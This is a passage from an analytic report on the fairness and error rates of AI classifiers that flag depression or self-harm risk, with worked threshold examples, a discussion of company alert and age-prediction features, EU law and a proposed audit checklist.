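In the worked example, lowering the threshold for men to equalise the error rates adds about seven false alarms for every additional depressed man found. That is worthwhile if a positive result triggers a helpline message, but not if it triggers a call to a guardian. Using separate thresholds also requires the service to know each user's gender and to decide how to handle people who decline to state it or are neither men nor women.

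#### Comparing people with their own past

Some people write about their feelings all the time, and others hardly ever do. A service can measure change from a person's usual level instead:

change = (today's score − usual score) / usual variation

Comparing each person's score with their own past scores removes stable differences in style, whatever group they come from. Suppose a woman's score is normally 0.30 and a man's is 0.15, and both vary by about 0.05. If hers rises to 0.45 and his to 0.30, each has risen by three times the usual variation. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss both changes, while a threshold of 0.4 would flag only hers.

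A personal baseline fails for new users, who have no usual level, and for people who have been depressed since joining, because their depression will look normal. A new job or an exam can also change a person's vocabulary without changing their mood. Saltz and Leibowicz add that people can move towards a crisis and back within one conversation, which is too fast for a method that compares weeks. A personal baseline can supplement a fixed threshold for explicit statements of danger, but should not replace it.

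#### Asking the person

Crisis services already train ordinary people to ask directly about self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz describe one method, Question, Persuade, Refer, in which a volunteer asks whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, encourages them to accept help, and directs them to it. One person they consulted suggested chatbots might take the volunteer's role.

Giving flagged people a questionnaire before acting would remove most false alarms in the example. If the questionnaire detected 85% of depressed people and wrongly picked out 15% of the rest, the number of healthy people flagged would fall from 2,760 to 414. About four in five of everyone still flagged would be depressed. Some depressed people would also lose their flag, bringing the total missed to 512 women and 405 men. These figures assume that the questionnaire and the classifier make their mistakes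 independently.

Questionnaire answers can bring back a labelling artefact. If depressed men understate their symptoms and the questionnaire detects only 70% of them, the two steps together will find 49% of depressed men and 68% of depressed women. People who expect a call to the police may also say they are fine.

Still, asking people directly can reveal their past behaviour, which is the strongest predictor of suicide. Most AI systems have no record of it, and adjusting scores cannot supply it. For most services, a sensible arrangement would be to keep gender out of the score but use it in audits, offer simple help to anyone above a low threshold, and ask before doing anything more intensive. The case for using age as an input is stronger, and services for minors need it anyway. But using age lowers older people's scores, so a service should first check how many depressed older people it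 already misses.

### When flags become the next training data

A classifier's output can determine whose illness is recorded. If a clinician sees only the people the classifier flags and identifies every true case among them, and the service records everyone else as healthy, the records will show depression in 12.8% of women (0.80 × 16%) and 7.0% of men (0.70 × 10%). The recorded ratio of women's rate to men's would be 1.83, although the true ratio is 1.6.

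If the developer uses these figures as the new base rates and keeps the threshold at 16%, scores fall for both groups, but more for men. The next round of records then includes even fewer ill men. The table follows the bell-curve example through several rounds.

| | Depressed women found | Depressed men found | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| After one update | 75% | 61% | 14 |
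| After two updates | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| After many updates | 74% | 56% | 18 |

The gap in this example grows because the service counts the people the classifier missed as healthy, not because anyone's mental health or writing has changed. Testing the classifier against the service's records would never reveal a missed case, since every recorded case is someone the classifier had flagged.

The solution is to assess some people whom the classifier did not flag. In the original example, 3.6% of unflagged men and 4.5% of unflagged women are depressed, so a random thousand of each would contain about 36 men and 45 women with depression. A questionnaire that wrongly picks out 15% of healthy people would add about 145 false cases to each thousand, so a clinician would also have to interview those with high scores. The developer can then estimate the missed cases in each group and correct the records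 before retraining.

False alarms can also reduce the data available for training later classifiers. A teenager whose parents got a needless alert may stop writing about feelings, and boys will have more reason to stop if alerts about them are more often wrong.

### What AI companies publish

OpenAI's flags have the most consequences. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes alerts to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. If software detects possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and contacts the parents when it sees signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepts some false alerts because it considers not alerting parents worse. It was also working out when to contact the police or emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

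OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that gives adults more control by letting them nominate another adult in advance. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a reviewer checks the conversation before any message goes out. The message gives the general reason for concern but no transcript. A false alarm does less harm because the user chose the recipient and heard about the alert first.

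Google uses its flags to display help. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a one-touch link from Gemini to crisis hotlines. The link stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

#### Predicting age

Which of these responses a user can get depends on their age, which companies often have to guess. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its model uses, including account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds general topics of conversation. When the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the settings for teenagers, which adults can reverse with a selfie or an identity document.

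Age-detection errors can put minors in the adult version of ChatGPT or adults in the teenage one. Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version. Neither article gives the share of adults misclassified as minors. If 10% of users were minors and the system misclassified 5% of adults (both figures are invented for illustration), the 12% error rate would put 1,200 minors in the adult version for every 100,000 users, while 4,500 adults would get the teenage one. About a third of the people in the teenage version would then be adults.

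These adults are unlikely to be a random selection. Students' topics and hours of use probably make them look younger than other adults, and 18- to 25-year-olds have the highest rate of anxiety symptoms of any adult age group. Age errors could therefore most often affect people who need support.

Anthropic requires Claude users to be 18 or over. In a post on user wellbeing, it says that it uses classifiers to flag people who state a younger age, and disables accounts once it confirms that they belong to minors. It was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age. An error here has the opposite effect from one at OpenAI, because a young person in distress loses the service instead of receiving extra protection.

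#### Error rates by group

The company documents described here contain no error rates by age or gender. Where they give figures, these mostly measure how well a model replies. OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. Both companies have since released newer models. A good reply to a test message also doesn't show that the detector behind a banner or an alert would have flagged the person.

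The standard for a good reply is uncertain. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a few points between groups could come from the raters.

Outside tests were less favourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family-technology organisation Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers said they were 13.

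The same testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent got an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history. If so, the system, like any method that relies on a person's past, is least useful to a teenager who first turns to it in a crisis. Reviewers may instead have recognised the new accounts as tests. The Institute's summary gives no separate results for girls and boys.

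When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside OpenAI knew how often the system failed to send an alert. They also reported that OpenAI had promised to include evaluations for under-18s in the documents that accompany new models. Those results would help, but a single figure for all minors could hide differences between girls and boys, or between 13- and 17-year-olds.

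Academic benchmarks have the same gap. Xiong and colleagues also test whether models recognise a crisis, but they compare age and gender groups only on supportive replies.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as the face or voice. The Act bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields notes that the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data and also covers inferring intentions.

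This ban does not cover inferring emotions from text alone, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), as reported in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. A university could therefore screen students' written messages for distress without breaching the ban. If it added a model to detect distress in students' voices, it would need to rely on the medical or safety exception.

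It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring depression from a voice. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the guidelines do not separate mood from emotion, so detecting a lasting low mood may or may not count as inferring an emotion.

A text classifier that falls outside the ban must still comply with other laws. A depression flag may count as health data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows companies to process such data only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent.

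Treating women and men differently raises a separate legal question. EU Directive 2004/113 prohibits sex discrimination in access to goods and services, but does not cover age. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. A developer should therefore not assume that a real difference in base rates is a sufficient legal defence for setting separate thresholds, although the case concerned insurance and does not settle whether a support service may do so.

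### People outside the two recorded genders

Almost all the evidence on gender gaps compares women with men. Cho points out that non-binary and transgender people have a higher risk of poor mental health, yet many platforms give them no accurate option when they register. Saltz and Leibowicz identify transgender youth as a group at elevated risk of suicide.

Every method that needs a group for each user fails for non-binary people. The surveys used earlier for base rates have no figure for them, so a developer can't calculate the prior correction. Using the women's or the men's threshold would be a guess. Comparing users with their own past and asking them directly both work without a category, which is a further reason to prefer these methods.

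An audit is harder when a group is small, but it can still be useful. For example, 200 of a service's 20,000 users might be non-binary, and 60 of those 200 might be depressed. If the classifier identifies 42 of the 60, its true positive rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 80%. This rules out a complete failure but doesn't show that the classifier works as well for non-binary users as for women. Inviting more non-binary users to take part in the audit would narrow the interval.

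A false alarm may also harm teenagers more than adults. A call home could expose a teenager to questions from parents who do not know their child is transgender, even if the alert contains no transcript. Adults can choose a trusted contact who does know, and teenagers would benefit from the same choice, with a clinician or school counsellor as an alternative to a parent.

### What a deployer should report

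- The meaning of the label, the source of the test data, and the exact version of the model, prompt and threshold.
- For each combination of age band and gender, the number of people tested with and without the condition, and the numbers missed and wrongly flagged per 10,000 users, with confidence intervals.
- The groups with too few people to test, including people outside the two recorded genders.
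- Every response a flag can trigger, the lowest score that triggers it, who else learns of it and how the user can reverse it.
- Whether the score or the response depends on age or gender, whether users stated these or software guessed them, and how often the guesses are wrong in each group.
- The share of correct and false flags that human reviewers pass on, by group.
- The rate of missed cases in a random sample of unflagged users, and whether earlier flags influenced the training data.
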